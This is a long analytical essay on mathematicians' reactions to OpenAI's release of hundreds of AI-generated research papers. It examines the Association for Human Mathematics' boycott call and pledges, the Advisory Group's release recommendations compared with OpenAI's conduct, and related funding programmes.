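The other possible accusation is that OpenAI published the results on 6 October. The Advisory Group's advice does not support this accusation. Once the results existed, the group wanted them published quickly, and OpenAI published them a week after receiving the advice. The AHM called its text a statement on the "Release of Mathematical Documents", and its later sentences discuss publishing 700 files and a "publication model", so a reader who knew only this text would probably think that the Advisory Group had opposed the release.

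The AHM could answer that OpenAI did not do everything the group asked for in a responsible release. For example, the group wanted the prompts for every result, and OpenAI supplied them for ten. It also wanted a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub page, while saying it was looking for an alternative. On this view, OpenAI relied on the group's permission to publish without meeting all the conditions. That would have been a fair complaint, but it is much narrower than the one the AHM made. OpenAI might reply that acting "as soon as possible" is hard to reconcile with the other requests, since a careful literature search for 722 papers takes time.

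### Disregard for research norms

The AHM infers "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" from OpenAI's treatment of its advisers. This is a value judgement, but it depends on facts, and "total" is wrong because OpenAI followed some of those norms. It published the number of problems it had tried and disclosed that its model had failed on most of them. It also published an estimate of the computing used and a history of corrections, and warned readers that some of the papers without Lean proofs might contain errors.

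The inference is also weak, because a request that nine advisers made in September is not yet a norm of science. Mathematical custom allows people to work on a problem in private, and some mathematicians have done so for years before telling anyone.

A few lines below the passage the AHM cited, AGMAI describes one of the most important norms in mathematics: authors should understand their paper's argument, have checked it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. OpenAI can promise to correct mistakes, but almost every paper came from a single prompt to a model, and nobody at the company could plausibly have understood 722 manuscripts from most broad areas of mathematics by 6 October. A better version of the AHM's charge would have been that OpenAI had published hundreds of papers without a human author who could explain them. This is a serious departure from how mathematicians work,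 and the charge would not have depended on the dispute about internal models.

The Advisory Group did accept that companies would have papers that "are not yet understood by anybody", and it proposed separate rules for them. It wanted companies to release these papers and then pay for the work of understanding them, without directing that work. OpenAI had promised money for workshops and conferences, but by 7 October it had not said how much.

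The AHM's claim that research norms "guarantee" that mathematics remains trustworthy, ethical and in the public interest is also too strong. False proofs have passed peer review, and a norm that authors should understand their work does not ensure that the work serves the public.

### Mathematicians' vision of progress

According to the AHM, mathematicians have "a particular vision of progress" that comes from the history of the field. The AHM does not define this vision in the statement. It comes closest on its home page, where it writes that progress "requires human expertise, cultivated through writing and careful thinking". The AHM concludes that automatic production of mathematics undermines the foundations of the field.

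Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT who was not writing for the AHM, had set out a fuller version of this idea three weeks earlier in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He wrote that answers can be useful, but that the main purpose of academic mathematics is understanding. The obvious reply is that people outside the field mostly want answers. An engineer who needs to know whether a method works may not care why it does.

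Cohn argues that this division of labour fails because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They may ask the wrong question and receive a correct answer to it. His title alludes to "technical debt", a software engineering term for the extra work that a quick solution creates later. His point gives the AHM a practical argument as well as a cultural one, because it implies that answers become less useful if understanding falls behind.

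The claim that mathematicians share one vision is harder to defend. Most would probably agree that understanding matters a great deal, but they disagree about what counts as understanding and how much an answer is worth without it.

Whether the AHM is right to reject "OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject" depends on how that disagreement is resolved. The AHM is wrong if a subject advances whenever somebody establishes an important new theorem, because the Unique Games result alone removed an assumption from two decades of other people's work. If a subject advances only when people understand more, the AHM's verdict was premature. Hardly anyone had had time to read the papers by 7 October, so it was too early to know how much mathematicians would learn from them, and the AHM presented a prediction as an observation.

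Some early readers had already reached the opposite view. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich as saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." It also reports that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. Kontorovich's remark is strong evidence that the work is important, but the AHM could fairly point to the word "human", since a person who proved such a theorem would also understand it and could teach it to others, which is what the AHM cares about.

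The AHM also asks its readers to treat this way of publishing results with "due skepticism". OpenAI asks for roughly the same caution about correctness in its own warning about the unchecked papers.

### "A demonstration of power"

The AHM says that releasing "over 700 files at once" demonstrates power and not scholarship. The number is correct, because the release contained 722 manuscripts plus the files of Lean code. But the manuscripts belong to 372 result families, so anyone who took each file to be a separate discovery would overcount by a factor of about two.

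The rest is a value judgement, though it has some support as a description of how the release felt. Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". OpenAI did have power that other people lacked, since nobody outside the company could query the model.

It is less clear that publishing everything at once was the objectionable part. OpenAI could have released ten papers a week for well over a year. The papers would have been easier to read at that pace, but OpenAI would also have known hundreds of answers that everyone else was still looking for, and decided each week which to reveal. A company that wanted to show its power over mathematicians might well have preferred a staggered release.

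The AHM seems to have advertising in mind. On its home page, it says the industry uses mathematics to promote its products "regardless of the consequences to our discipline". The Advisory Group had a similar worry and strongly recommended that companies not treat mathematical results as marketing. When the group asked for the cost of each computation, OpenAI answered with an average in hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product it sells. This small detail fits the suspicion, but the unit is also one that many readers know, and using it doesn't prove a motive.

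### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The AHM ends its statement with its main demand, urging mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI" and to return to a science that puts human understanding first.

The statement mentions only OpenAI, while the promise that AHM members make covers every commercial AI company. But the AHM addresses the statement to all mathematicians, including the large majority who have not joined.

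The AHM does not say what counts as work. Employees and paid consultants clearly count. It is less clear whether a mathematician who uses ChatGPT to look for references does, though the AHM probably did not mean to include such people, because about a third of its own members have not promised to keep AI out of their research. The Advisory Group is the most awkward case. If the call covers its members, the AHM is quoting their advice while asking them to stop giving it. This is consistent, since a critic can hold a company to the advice of people the critic thinks should not be advising it. But if the members stopped, the AHM would lose the source of its most specific complaint.

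Two weeks later, another group of mathematicians recommended nearly the opposite. Thirty-two people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for "sustained partnerships" with AI companies. This support is not very surprising, since some participants came from industry. The AHM might recognise the report's conditions, which are that the mathematical community should guide the partnerships and that they should put people first, especially students. Both groups aim for human understanding, but they disagree about whether mathematicians can pursue it while working with the companies.

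### The argument behind the statement

The AHM makes its case in about 200 words and leaves several steps for the reader to fill in. With those steps added, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematics advances only when people understand more of it.
2. OpenAI's release provides answers without that understanding.
3. The release therefore does not advance mathematics.
4. OpenAI also did the work without being asked and against its advisers' wishes, which violates the norms of research.
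5. Mathematicians should not work with a company that behaves in this way.
6. They should therefore stop working with OpenAI.

The AHM states the third, fourth and sixth steps and leaves the others implicit. The first step needs the word "only". Many people who welcomed the release could agree that understanding is the most important kind of progress, but the third step fails if a correct answer has any value of its own. Whether the second step is true can change over time, because a proof that nobody understands today may be in a textbook in ten years. Within a few months of OpenAI's unit-distance result, mathematicians had written five papers that built on it. The AHM would need to show that releasing hundreds of results at once is different, perhaps because there are too few people to study them.

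The fifth step matters most for the demand, but the AHM doesn't defend it. Even if the release was worthless, mathematicians could ignore it. To justify a boycott, the AHM has to argue either that leaving would change what OpenAI does for the better or that staying is wrong whatever the effect. The first argument is a prediction, and Hairer joined the Advisory Group because he thinks the opposite, that a company with no mathematicians to advise it will publish worse papers. The second argument is a matter of conscience, and the AHM's home page gives a reason for it, saying that the AHM strives "not to be complicit" in the social, environmental and economic harm that it attributes to the AI industry. Someone who accepts that reason could refuse to work with OpenAI even if every paper in the release were correct, well written and easy to understand.

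## The members' pledge and the case for it

Members of the AHM promise more than the AHM asked of other mathematicians on 7 October. Everyone who joins makes two public promises and can choose to make a third. On its membership page, the Association for Human Mathematics sets them out in this order:

1. Members do not provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
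2. Members do not publish mathematical texts that AI models have generated, including papers, books, reviews, referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials.
3. Members of the AI-free caucus also do not use AI models "in a research capacity". This promise is optional.

Members also agree to tell their collaborators about these promises.

### What the promises rule out

The promise about companies has no exception for people who already work for one. Going by its wording, an OpenAI employee would have to resign before joining, even if they worked on a safety team. But the promise covers only commercial companies, so a member could still build AI systems at a university or non-profit laboratory.

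The pledge covers only things that a mathematician gives to a company, and money is not among them. A member can therefore pay for ChatGPT without breaking the pledge, unless typing an unpublished idea into it counts as providing mathematical knowledge. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of unpublished work in this way, and OpenAI denies that it did.

The promise about publishing restricts wording, not ideas, so a member outside the caucus could ask a model for a proof, check it, and write it up in their own words. The promise probably rules out machine translation, because the AHM says that members "only publish their own writing" and the translated words would come from an AI tool, even though the ideas would be the member's. A co-author who has not joined is free to use AI, but any part of a joint paper they draft with ChatGPT also appears under the member's name, which is presumably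 why members have to warn their collaborators. The texts that the AHM names do not include computer code, so a member outside the caucus could probably publish a calculation that relied on an AI-written program.

The AHM lists finding proofs, exploring examples and posing research questions among the things caucus members do without AI. Members can still use a chatbot to write an email. Using AI to search for earlier papers is a borderline case, because searching is part of research but the AHM doesn't list it. Members can use Lean, which checks proofs by applying fixed rules and is not an AI model. But asking an AI model to translate a proof into Lean, as OpenAI does, would probably break the pledge.

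The membership page mentions no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody can easily tell whether a colleague has consulted a chatbot in private. But members risk their reputations, because the AHM publishes their names and marks each caucus member with a small square.

### Who has joined

The Association for Human Mathematics said in its founding notice that anyone was free to join, but its membership page limits membership to people in mathematical research "at the graduate level and higher". This includes doctoral students but excludes most undergraduates and interested outsiders.

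Membership grew by about a quarter, from 808 in early October to 1,008 on 21 October. The caucus grew from 532 to 654 over the same period, according to Actu Alt Plus, so its share of the membership stayed at about 65%. The other 354 members had not promised to keep AI out of their research.

Only caucus members promise not to use AI models in their research, but after the association's membership passed a thousand, several news sites attributed the promise to all members. On 23 October, 凤凰网's *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* ("A thousand of the world's top mathematicians unite to resist AI", 2026) reported that more than a thousand mathematicians had made the promise. The French site Developpez.com made the same claim in the headline *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. Both overstated the number of abstainers by about half.

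The two articles probably share a source. Both call the organisation an association of "human mathematicians", which is not its name, and 凤凰网 credits the story to unnamed foreign media. Its headline also exaggerates by calling the members "top mathematicians", since the article itself says they include doctoral students as well as professors.

### The working groups

Mathematicians at all career stages run the AHM collectively, and members can choose to join its working groups on teaching, hiring and journals. The AHM wants these groups to produce policy proposals and practical tools. It says journals face "an explosion in AI-coauthored submissions" and that students are losing chances to learn mathematics deeply.

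These proposals had apparently not come out by 22 October, when Actu Alt Plus listed them among the developments to watch, but six weeks is a short time for volunteers to write a hiring policy.

Other writers had already made concrete suggestions. Max Weinreich, who works on algebraic dynamics, wants every mathematics department to set up a committee on AI without waiting for a national plan. Departments could restrict AI in student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. The astrophysicist Mario Pasquato has proposed limiting how many scientific papers a person may publish each year, which would make it less rewarding to produce them in bulk. The AHM has not necessarily adopted any of these ideas, but they show what policies on its three topics might look like.

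Reserving posts would be the most contentious of them. Supporters can argue that without such posts, people who choose to work more slowly will lose every competition for jobs. But a department that reserved posts would be judging candidates partly on their attitude to a technology, and would need a way to verify that they had not used it.

### The case against the companies

The AHM explains its position in a few short paragraphs on its website. Before the AHM was announced, mathematicians had made longer arguments for similar commitments. In *News, rumors, gossip*, an August 2026 post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, the mathematician Michael Harris describes two of these mathematicians: Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, and Weinreich, whose preprint *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* argues for "total opposition" to the use of AI in mathematics.

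Chu wrote the first of three essays, *Mathematicians need to act*, on the day OpenAI announced its ten results in August. One result was that a nonsofic group exists, an algebraic object that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. Chu had learned about the problem as an undergraduate, and wrote that the news "ruined my morning". Chu's third essay, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, followed within about two weeks and took a harder line.

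Chu's first complaint is that the companies trained their models on mathematicians' papers and textbooks, and that the models now threaten those mathematicians' jobs. Chu thinks many of them wrote for humanity as a whole and did not expect private companies to use their work to build products that would disrupt mathematical research. This argument is about fairness, so it would still have some force if courts ruled that the training was legal. It would be weaker if the companies paid for what they used, and Chu lists demanding payment among the ways mathematicians could exercise their power.

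The AHM's second complaint is that the industry uses mathematics to advertise its products. According to Chu, a company's value and prestige rise when it announces a famous theorem, and they rise more if the theorem is important. But most people cannot judge a proof, so the company needs mathematicians to check it, improve the write-up and tell reporters that it matters. Chu would therefore refuse free subscriptions and paid partnerships as well as jobs. The AHM's pledge is a little less strict, because it restricts what members give to a company and does not mention what they accept.

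Someone who appears to work at Google replied to Harris's post that it was a "common misconception" that AI companies wanted to solve mathematics as a marketing gimmick. The commenter said that Google employs many people with a background in mathematics who try problems on its products for fun, and that staff were overexcited at first but had since shown "considerable restraint behind the scenes". An insider knows more than outsiders about a company's motives but also has a reason to present them favorably. Even if the account is accurate, it does not fully answer Chu, because a company can gain publicity from a theorem that its employees proved out of curiosity.

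The third complaint concerns harm to society. Chu mentions AI's electricity use, unpopular data centres, biased algorithms and the use of AI in war. The larger worry is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every intellectual task. Chu calls it irresponsible to begin a scientific project that would be disastrous if it succeeded, and compares it to engineering highly contagious pathogens, which would be wrong even though people could learn a great deal from it. Chu also borrows a phrase from Weinreich and calls AI "the Manhattan Project of our time".

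On this view, a mathematician who helps an AI company shares responsibility for what it does. The AHM's wish to avoid complicity rests on the same idea. The conclusion follows only if the industry does more harm than good, and a mathematician who expects AI to cure diseases might well reject that. The argument also applies less clearly to safety work. Chu wants more people to work on AI safety, but doubts that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do much good, because they may help to legitimise the companies. The AHM's promise does not allow a member who disagrees with Chu to join one of those teams.

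Chu is willing to consider tactics the AHM does not ask for, including filling the public literature with faulty mathematics to damage the models trained on it. Doing so would also mislead human readers, and it is hard to reconcile with Chu's demand that people not pollute the literature with unreliable AI output.

### The case against the tools

None of these complaints would apply to an AI model that a university built with permission, ran on clean electricity and gave away for free. The AI-free caucus would still refuse to use it in research, because its promise covers AI models in general. To justify that refusal, its members need an argument about what the tools do to mathematicians.

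The main argument is that people understand mathematics better when they do it themselves. Chu compares mathematics to a living language. People spend much of their time listening to others, but they learn the language because they expect to speak it one day. Chu says that "People don't learn dead languages very well," and that mathematics would become more like Latin if AI models wrote all the proofs and people only read them.

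Unnamed members have given more personal versions of this reason. According to 凤凰网, they regard mathematics as a craft in which hard work, deep thought and the satisfaction of finishing matter. They don't want to switch off the thinking part of their brains and hand their research to a machine, and they refuse to publish results they cannot fully understand and confirm. Someone can hold this view without believing that AI harms anybody else.

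The argument is more practical when applied to students. Supervisors often start doctoral students on manageable problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case or applying a method from one field to another. The results may be modest, but students learn the techniques of their field by working them out. AI models are especially good at these problems. Chu argues that if anyone can get the answers from a model, journals will expect harder results, and beginners may be unable to produce them.

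Gowers has raised the same concern but sees a possible solution, as Chu acknowledges. Journals could ask for results that a person and a model can prove together but the model cannot prove alone, and a student might find this easier than proving something unaided. This would work only while there were enough such results, and a model that can prove the Unique Games conjecture from a single prompt may leave few within a beginner's reach.

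Chu also reports that students at many universities hand in perfect homework and then do very badly in exams. This is probably the most direct evidence that AI can interfere with learning, although Chu gives no figures and the students may be using AI for work they would once have copied from friends. A professor who joins the caucus does not stop undergraduates from using ChatGPT, so the AHM's teaching group may matter more to this problem than the pledge.

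Another worry is that AI makes mathematicians reluctant to share ideas. Chu had a promising strategy for proving a result. Carrying it out would take a person perhaps three to six months and produce a paper of about 70 pages. It was reasonably safe to tell a colleague about it, because few people would spend half a year on somebody else's idea, and others would think badly of anyone who did. But Chu estimated that a leading model could write the same paper for about $200. If so, a student has good reason to keep quiet about an idea at conferences until the paper is ready, and people lose some of the conversations that help them learn mathematics.

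Abstaining does not protect anyone from this. A caucus member who talks freely about an unfinished proof can still lose it to someone who uses AI, and is probably more exposed than a faster colleague. Chu's complaint is therefore partly about what other people do, which is why Chu calls for a moratorium on asking models to prove new theorems and does not treat abstention as only a private choice. Chu accepts that if two people are racing to prove a statement and one wins by working faster, nobody has done anything wrong. Chu thinks mathematicians should avoid winning the race with AI, but admits to having no coherent moral theory that separates the two cases.

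Finally, people might leave mathematics. Many mathematicians enjoy solving problems and believe that this is how they contribute. If a model does it better, some will choose another career, and fewer people will understand research mathematics. Chu reports that doctoral students of the same age overwhelmingly say they would leave if conditions got worse in this way. The sample is small and informal, and people do not always do what they say they will, but students at the start of their careers have the most time to change course.

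Abstainers also give up help with finding errors. The commenter on Harris's post wrote that almost every long mathematics paper contains serious mistakes, and that AI models now help find many of them. Checking a draft for errors is part of research, so a caucus member would probably have to do without this help. The caucus values understanding, and a reader learns little from an incorrect proof.

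### Why only one promise is optional

A mathematician can accept the case against the companies but not the one against the tools. Harris saw this at a number theory conference in Utah in August. Silicon Reckoner reports that almost everyone there hated the AI industry. Some participants agreed with Weinreich's total opposition, and others were ready for Chu's moratorium. But all four of the colleagues Harris had lunch with one day subscribed to commercial AI services and used them in research, "so far with moderation".

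The AHM's rules suit such a group fairly well. People who dislike the industry but find its products useful can make the two compulsory promises, and those who object to the tools can join the caucus. In its general statements, however, the AHM calls AI tools a threat to mathematical understanding, so about a third of its members have joined an organisation that condemns tools they are still free to use.

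Chu moved from one position towards the other in less than two weeks. In the first essay, Chu admitted to using AI models in the past year and finding them fun and helpful for learning mathematics. Chu also imagined a field stuck on a famous conjecture for 80 years, in which 60% of the mathematicians wanted to try AI. Chu saw nothing wrong with that, since mathematicians would have made the decision together. By the third essay, Chu no longer considered this ethical.

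Chu had come to see using a tool as supporting the company that sells it. When a mathematician proves an important theorem with a commercial model, the company benefits, even if the mathematician works for a university and has never spoken to anyone at the company. On this view, the case against the companies is also a case against their tools. The view also implies that the AHM's compulsory promises do not go far enough, because a member outside the caucus could use ChatGPT to find a famous proof, write it up by hand, and give OpenAI excellent publicity. The AHM would presumably have to decide whether that broke the promise about companies. The argument does not cover the free university model, which only the case against the tools themselves can rule out.

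### The price of abstaining

Chu considers whether mathematicians have a duty to use AI, and borrows an example from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, about a doctor with a tool that lets them diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately. Goh and Chu agree that the doctor would be wrong not to use it. They are less sure about an office worker who could get twice as much done, or an artist who could finish a week's commission in a day, and they think most mathematicians are more like these two. Chu allows for exceptions, such as someone whose work on error-correcting codes could help build a quantum computer that greatly improved people's lives.

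A related objection is that taxpayers fund mathematicians to prove theorems and deserve as many as possible. Chu answers that the public benefits mainly from mathematicians teaching calculus to future engineers, training graduate students and explaining the subject to everyone else. This is persuasive for most of pure mathematics, but less so for results that other people want to apply. It is also a reason to keep teaching, which mathematicians could do while using AI.

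Some people propose that AI should find the proofs while mathematicians study them and teach them to one another. Chu finds this interesting and agrees that universities should reward explanation more. But mathematicians would lose most of the original work that attracted them to the subject, and the companies would still profit.

Chu takes one objection more seriously than the rest. If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and AI can help people understand more, then a ban seems self-defeating. Chu first replies that there is little point in advancing mathematics if people lose interest in it, but then concedes that it would progress more slowly without AI and says that the ethical reasons for refusing are strong enough anyway. The case therefore depends heavily on Chu's view of the industry. A mathematician who thinks the companies are mostly harmless would need the argument about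 skill to outweigh the lost progress by itself, and Chu does not claim that it does.

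## The Advisory Group's recommendations

The nine mathematicians of the Advisory Group take a position between that of the AHM, which wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that of OpenAI, which wants to keep testing its models on open problems. In its recommendations of 29 September, AGMAI asks AI companies to stop giving advanced problems to models that outsiders cannot use, and explains how they should release any results those models have already produced.

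The group's reasoning is similar to that of a clinic that advises people not to inject drugs but may still give them clean needles. The drawback is that a company can follow some of the release rules, ignore the request to stop, and still truthfully say it drew on the group's advice, as OpenAI did a week later.

### Three principles

The recommendations rest on three principles:

1. A company whose models produce significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
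2. A company that publishes mathematics without human understanding must take responsibility for making sure that understanding follows, and should help to pay for it.
3. Mathematicians should lead that work themselves. AI companies should not direct it, even if their own models produced the results.

The group asked mathematicians for their views and says a "clear plurality" of those who replied, which could be less than half, supported its recommendations.

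The duty to ensure that understanding follows is odd, because nobody can force mathematicians to take an interest in a theorem. A company that hired people and told them which proofs to study would be directing the work, which the group rules out. In practice, the company can fund the work but somebody else has to decide how to spend the money.

Speed can also conflict with quality. The group says a company need not hold back a paper for a Lean proof if the delay would be unacceptable, as long as it states clearly how much of the paper a computer has checked. The group makes no such allowance for citations and readable prose, because it thinks language models make it easy to improve a first draft. It says a company that cannot reach a high standard must still do the best it can.

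### What a responsible release involves

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants them to follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Talks are a useful test because a speaker who hasn't understood the argument will struggle to answer colleagues' questions. An AI company could follow this route for a proof its model found, provided one of its own mathematicians had studied it closely enough.

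For papers that nobody understands yet, AGMAI sets out a longer list of duties.

The company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. Otherwise, it could excuse a missing citation by saying that its model rediscovered the idea, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a model did that or reproduced the idea from its training data. By this standard, OpenAI should have cited the two papers it seemed to overlook in August, whether or not its model had seen them.

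The group also recommends that companies have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements of the theorems. It warns against "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" that make a paper almost incomprehensible. It wants companies to do this work themselves rather than leave it to mathematicians.

For each result, the company should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. The group also encourages companies to publish the model's first drafts, which could show more clearly how the model arrived at a proof.

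Where possible, a paper should come with a Lean proof and a "challenge file" that states the theorem separately. A program called Comparator can then confirm that the proof matches this statement, so a person only has to check the statement.

For the release as a whole, the Advisory Group asks the company to put its papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and not to treat them as marketing. The company should explain how it chose the problems and say how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. It should also pay for the work of understanding the results, and pay more if they are important or complicated. Existing nonprofits, which have procedures for awarding grants, should choose who receives the money, rather than the company or the Advisory Group.

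Finally, the group comments on access to powerful models. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), who liked the recommendations, took this part to mean that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. If OpenAI gave every mathematician its strongest model, it would meet one of the Advisory Group's main objections but would probably worry the AHM more, because the AHM regards the tools themselves as a threat.

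### How the October release compares

OpenAI followed the recommendations unevenly:

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | OpenAI called it important to continue | Not met |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | OpenAI published them 15 days after it had announced that they existed | Met |
| Find and cite earlier work | OpenAI promised better citations in future releases | Partly met |
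| Write readable papers | OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives | Not met |
| Record changes and make papers citable | OpenAI kept every version and gave each paper a citation block, according to Constantin | Mostly met |
| Do not treat results as marketing | OpenAI stated the computing used in hours of ChatGPT Pro, which it sells | Disputed |
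| Name the model | OpenAI called it an "internal frontier model" and linked it to the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
| Publish prompts and a reasoning summary for every result | OpenAI did so for ten results, according to Leech and colleagues | Partly met |
| Give the time and cost of every result | OpenAI gave an average amount of computing | Partly met |
| Supply formal proofs where possible | OpenAI supplied complete ones for about 42% of results, according to Leech and colleagues | Partly met |
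| Report failures on comparable problems | OpenAI disclosed about 4,000 attempts, according to Constantin | Mostly met |
| Explain how it chose the problems | OpenAI did not explain this in its announcement | Unknown |
| Pay for human understanding | OpenAI pledged $5 million in mid-October, according to Euronews | Met after the release |
| Let existing nonprofits distribute the money | OpenAI pledged it to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews | Met after the release |
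| Give mathematicians equitable access to the model | OpenAI said it was working on a release but gave no date | Not met |

OpenAI did fairly well on requests that it could satisfy once for the whole collection, such as counting its attempts or keeping a record of changes, but worse on those that required separate work for every result. The size of the release partly excuses this, because a proper literature search for 372 result families is a lot of work even with a model's help. But it does not explain the missing prompts. OpenAI must have had them when it ran the model, and publishing them would have taken no mathematical effort.

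Prompts matter because they can contain part of the solution. If somebody at OpenAI suggested a strategy in a prompt, that person deserves some of the credit, and so does anyone who published the strategy earlier. Prompts are available for ten of the 372 families, so outsiders can check fewer than 3% of the families for such hints. Those ten may not be typical if OpenAI chose them because they were its best-known results.

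The average computing figure causes a similar problem. For example, OpenAI described the zeta-function result as an exception. Leech and colleagues took this to mean that the model had needed far more than three hours of computing, whereas Constantin mentions only the human editing. Both could be right. A separate figure for each result, as the group had requested, would have settled the question.

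Citations are harder to judge. In *Cited by AGI*, Will DePue counted 16,576 references to work by 9,399 human authors in the 722 manuscripts, about 23 per manuscript. The model clearly acknowledged earlier work on these problems. But the number of references overstates how widely it cited, because related manuscripts often cite the same people. The most cited author, Osamu Fujino, has 120 citations, but they come from just 12 families of related manuscripts.

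The count also cannot show whether a reference is missing. A paper with 40 references can still omit the one that introduced its main idea, which is the omission the group cares about most. Finding it usually takes a specialist in the field, so nobody can yet reliably judge all 372 families. OpenAI's promise to improve its citations suggests that it knew of some gaps.

The failure count is also hard to judge without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems for its 4,000 attempts. The group had asked about problems "of comparable difficulty". A 9% success rate would be less impressive if a model had first picked out the questions that looked easiest to solve than if mathematicians had chosen the ones they most wanted answered. OpenAI could clear this up by describing its selection method in a paragraph.

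OpenAI has a better excuse for using its own GitHub page. It could not have met the group's request for an independent repository by itself, because the repository would have had to agree to take hundreds of papers that no human author could vouch for. For now, readers must rely on OpenAI's promise to keep the old versions available. They would not have to if an independent archive held the papers.

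### The Simons Foundation programme

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private American funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians "navigate" the AI era. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are partners in the effort.

According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) ("$15 million! OpenAI joins Anthropic to ask mathematicians to mark AI's exam papers"), OpenAI is giving $5 million in funding, plus models and computing power. Anthropic also committed $5 million, but that figure includes computing power and access to its model Claude, so its cash contribution is smaller. That presumably leaves about $5 million of the $15 million for the foundation itself.

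EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will use a proposal process to choose whom to support. The money can pay for workshops, conferences and other activities that should help researchers assess results involving AI, compare their views on using it, and develop standards for reviewing such work. Supported researchers will also have access to the companies' AI tools and computing resources. OpenAI said it would give more details of its planned workshops later, but set no date.

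This is close to what the Advisory Group had in mind. The Simons Foundation has supported mathematics for decades, helped fund the development of Lean, and already has a system for awarding grants. If the foundation really makes the decisions, a mathematician could use the money to show that an OpenAI paper is wrong or unoriginal, and OpenAI would have no say.

The free tools are more awkward because a grant that comes with access to Claude or an OpenAI model encourages people to study AI-written proofs with more AI and introduces potential customers to the companies' products. This is far from directing the research, since nobody has to use the tools. But a mathematician in the AI-free caucus would get less out of the programme than a colleague willing to use them.

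AHM members can probably apply, because their pledge does not restrict the money they accept. A strict member might still worry that running a workshop on OpenAI's theorems would give the company publicity, which the pledge forbids.

It is hard to say whether the sum is large enough. OpenAI's $5 million is about $13,000 for each of the 372 families, which might pay a junior researcher for two or three months. All $15 million would come to about $40,000 per family. Not every family needs that much attention, and a few important ones will need far more. But the money is also meant to help with other AI-generated mathematics, which both companies have continued to produce.

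Four days after the announcement, the Simons Foundation invited applications for a related type of grant. *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) set a deadline of 1 December for awards in 2027. It is unclear whether the companies' money will pay for these grants. Recipients will probably start work months after the October release, and by then mathematicians will have more AI-written papers to read.

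### What the group said after the release

The Advisory Group's members believed that OpenAI still had duties after publication. Constantin reports that they called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. This fits the group's principle that a company remains responsible until people understand its results. The remark is neither approval nor criticism of how OpenAI handled the release.

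The group may also have given OpenAI advice that the public has not seen. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had been "consulting with" the group and had drawn on "their advice and public recommendations", which suggests that the advice was separate from the recommendations. Separate advice would make sense, because the group had described its task as helping OpenAI with one particular release, while its published recommendations are for any AI company. The group's members also accepted ordinary confidentiality requirements, so they may have discussed unpublished results with OpenAI that they could not mention in public.

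AGMAI promised on its website to publish its recommendations to AI companies. A private conversation about something like the layout of a repository would hardly break that promise. But if members had privately told OpenAI that it could go ahead without meeting some of their public requests, mathematicians would have good reason to want to know. There is no evidence that they did. Still, the possibility shows why advisers who want to be trusted should put as much as possible in writing.

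### Whether mathematicians should advise a company at all

Martin Hairer gave four reasons for joining the group, including his complaint about the poor scholarship of AI releases. He thought mathematicians should answer a request for advice even if OpenAI had not made it in good faith.

Hairer also thought that AI had already changed mathematical research and would raise difficult questions about credit, priority and understanding. Mathematicians will have to settle many of these among themselves, but he saw no sense in refusing on principle to talk to the companies, and compared such a refusal to behaving like an ostrich.

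He also argued that if the mathematicians had turned OpenAI down without even trying, they would have given it an easy publicity victory, because it could have portrayed them as "out of touch luddites".

His last reason was personal. In the Fields medallists' declaration, which nearly 8,000 people had endorsed by then, he had called on the companies to act. He felt it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to set up a line of communication for fear that some colleagues might criticise him.

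The main objection is that a company can use its advisers' reputations to make its conduct look respectable. This concern lies behind the AHM's remark about legitimacy, and OpenAI's October announcement provides some evidence for it. OpenAI linked the group to the Institute for Advanced Study, a world-famous research centre, but left out the group's request to stop. A reader who knew nothing else could easily have concluded that nine eminent mathematicians were content with what OpenAI was doing.

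Hairer had expected the companies to "spin" whatever the group said. He accepted this in order to have some influence, so his case depends on whether the group had any influence.

The Advisory Group's advice probably had some influence on OpenAI, which did two things the group had publicly asked for. In October, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had attempted, which it had not done in August. It also put $5 million into a fund that an outside foundation controls, 16 days after the group had recommended an arrangement of that kind. The advice may not have caused either change. Others had already criticised OpenAI for hiding its failures, and a foundation and two rival companies may well have needed more than 16 days to agree on a joint programme.

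A sceptic could reply that these concessions were easy for OpenAI to make. It refused the requests that would have limited its research or loosened its control, such as giving up tests on internal models. On this view, advisers mostly help a company find out which criticisms it can answer easily. The October release fits that description quite well, although an easy improvement, such as reporting how often the model fails, can still be useful to mathematicians.

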